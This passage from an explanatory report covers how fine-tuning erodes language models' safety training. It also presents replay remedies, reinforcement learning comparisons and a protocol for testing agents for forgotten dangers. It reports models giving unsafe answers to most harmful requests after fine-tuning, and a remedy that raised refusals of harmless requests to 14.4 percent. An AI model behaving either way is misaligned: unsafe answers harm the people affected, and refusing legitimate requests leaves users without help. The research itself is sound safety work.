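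None of these dangers was rare. Running faster earned the robots more reward, so the speed limit affected them constantly and they had many chances to relearn it. An agent that meets its danger once in 1,000 trips has far fewer chances.

### Recent results in language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and then they or their customers often train them further on other tasks. This fine-tuning can make the models less safe. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the loss of safety as a structural property of fine-tuning because it can occur even when the new data are harmless. The paper adds that most methods for preventing forgetting aim to preserve skills rather than safety.

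In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school maths problems. Afterwards, it gave unsafe answers to 66 percent of harmful requests. The figure was 46 percent when they fine-tuned it on programming instead, and 6 percent for film reviews, so the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the new task.

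The most reliable remedy was a form of replay. The trainers stored 250 safety examples with the numerical outputs the safe model had produced for them. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model for departing from those outputs. After maths training, only 0.5 percent of its answers were unsafe, while its score on maths problems fell from 24.8 to 22.0 percent. With EWC, 44.8 percent of answers were unsafe.

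Replay also worked when a tenth of the new data was harmful requests with harmful answers. The model gave unsafe answers to 76.7 percent of requests without replay, 3.5 percent with 50 stored examples, and 2.3 percent with 250. But with replay it also refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 1.3 percent.

Replay worked here, although replaying catastrophes had failed in the earlier work on intrinsic fear, possibly because each stored safety example includes the right response. A stored catastrophe shows the agent only the outcome, so it still has to work out where it should have turned back.

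Reinforcement learning may do less damage than training on example answers. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied models that were rewarded for correct maths answers or working code and penalised for moving too far from the original model. Their share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points on average, while it rose by 25 points in two models fine-tuned on worked examples. Other groups had trained those two models on their own data, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Some results also got worse under reinforcement learning. In one model with 32 billion parameters, the share of harmful answers on the largest test set rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent.

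The theory in the same paper gives a condition under which safety survives. Treat each answer as following one of several patterns, where pattern r succeeds at the task with probability g(r). The best policy under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each pattern by a factor proportional to

e^(g(r)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If safe and unsafe patterns succeed equally often, training does not change the balance between them. If unsafe patterns succeed more often, it favours them. Cho and colleagues used β = 0.001 for their largest model, so in theory a pattern that succeeds just one percentage point more often would become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. With so weak a penalty, safety depends on the new rewards not favouring unsafe behaviour, or on training stopping early.

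That condition fails for the robots with a speed limit, because breaking the limit earns more reward. It also fails for the delivery robot, because a clean trip earns more on the short route.

### A test for forgetting

A trainer can check for forgetting by returning the agent to the danger at intervals, in a simulator where a fault does no harm:

1. After the first fault, save the situation in which the agent made the mistake. For the robot, this is the fork, along with the weather, the load and the state of the wheels. Prepare some variations and keep them out of training.
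2. At regular intervals, and immediately after every change of task, copy the agent and switch off learning in the copy. Otherwise the copy may relearn the lesson during the test and appear to have remembered it.
3. Place the copy at the fork many times, both with and without exploration.
4. Record how often it chooses the short route, what probability or value it gives that choice, and how often a fault follows.
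5. Let a second copy continue learning from simulated clean trips, and count how many it takes before it prefers the short route again.

Testers can detect forgetting much sooner by counting attempts than by counting accidents. If the robot chooses the short route on 1 percent of trips, the tester needs about 300 trips for a 95 percent chance of seeing an attempt. Only one attempt in 1,000 leads to a fault, so the tester would need about 300,000 trips for the same chance of seeing an accident. If a Blocker protects the robot, the tester may never see an accident, even when the robot has forgotten the danger completely.

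One test at the end of training is not enough, because the lesson can disappear and return, as it did in Pong. If the lesson is missing 5 percent of the time, a tester needs about 60 tests at random times for a 95 percent chance of catching a lapse. The agent's value estimates can give an earlier warning. A robot whose estimate for the short route has risen from −498 to 0.9 still takes the safe route whenever it isn't exploring, but one or two trips on the short route without incident would make it switch.

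The fifth step detects overwriting, which cannot happen in a copy with learning switched off. With α = 0.1, the second copy returns to the short route after 59 clean trips, whereas the Bayesian calculation requires roughly 10,000.

If a test shows that the agent has forgotten a danger, the trainer can go back to an earlier copy of the agent or replay the saved fault during training. As with any replay, the fault has to stay in proportion to the clean trips. Testing the agent on the variations kept out of training then shows whether it has relearned the danger or only the situation it rehearsed.
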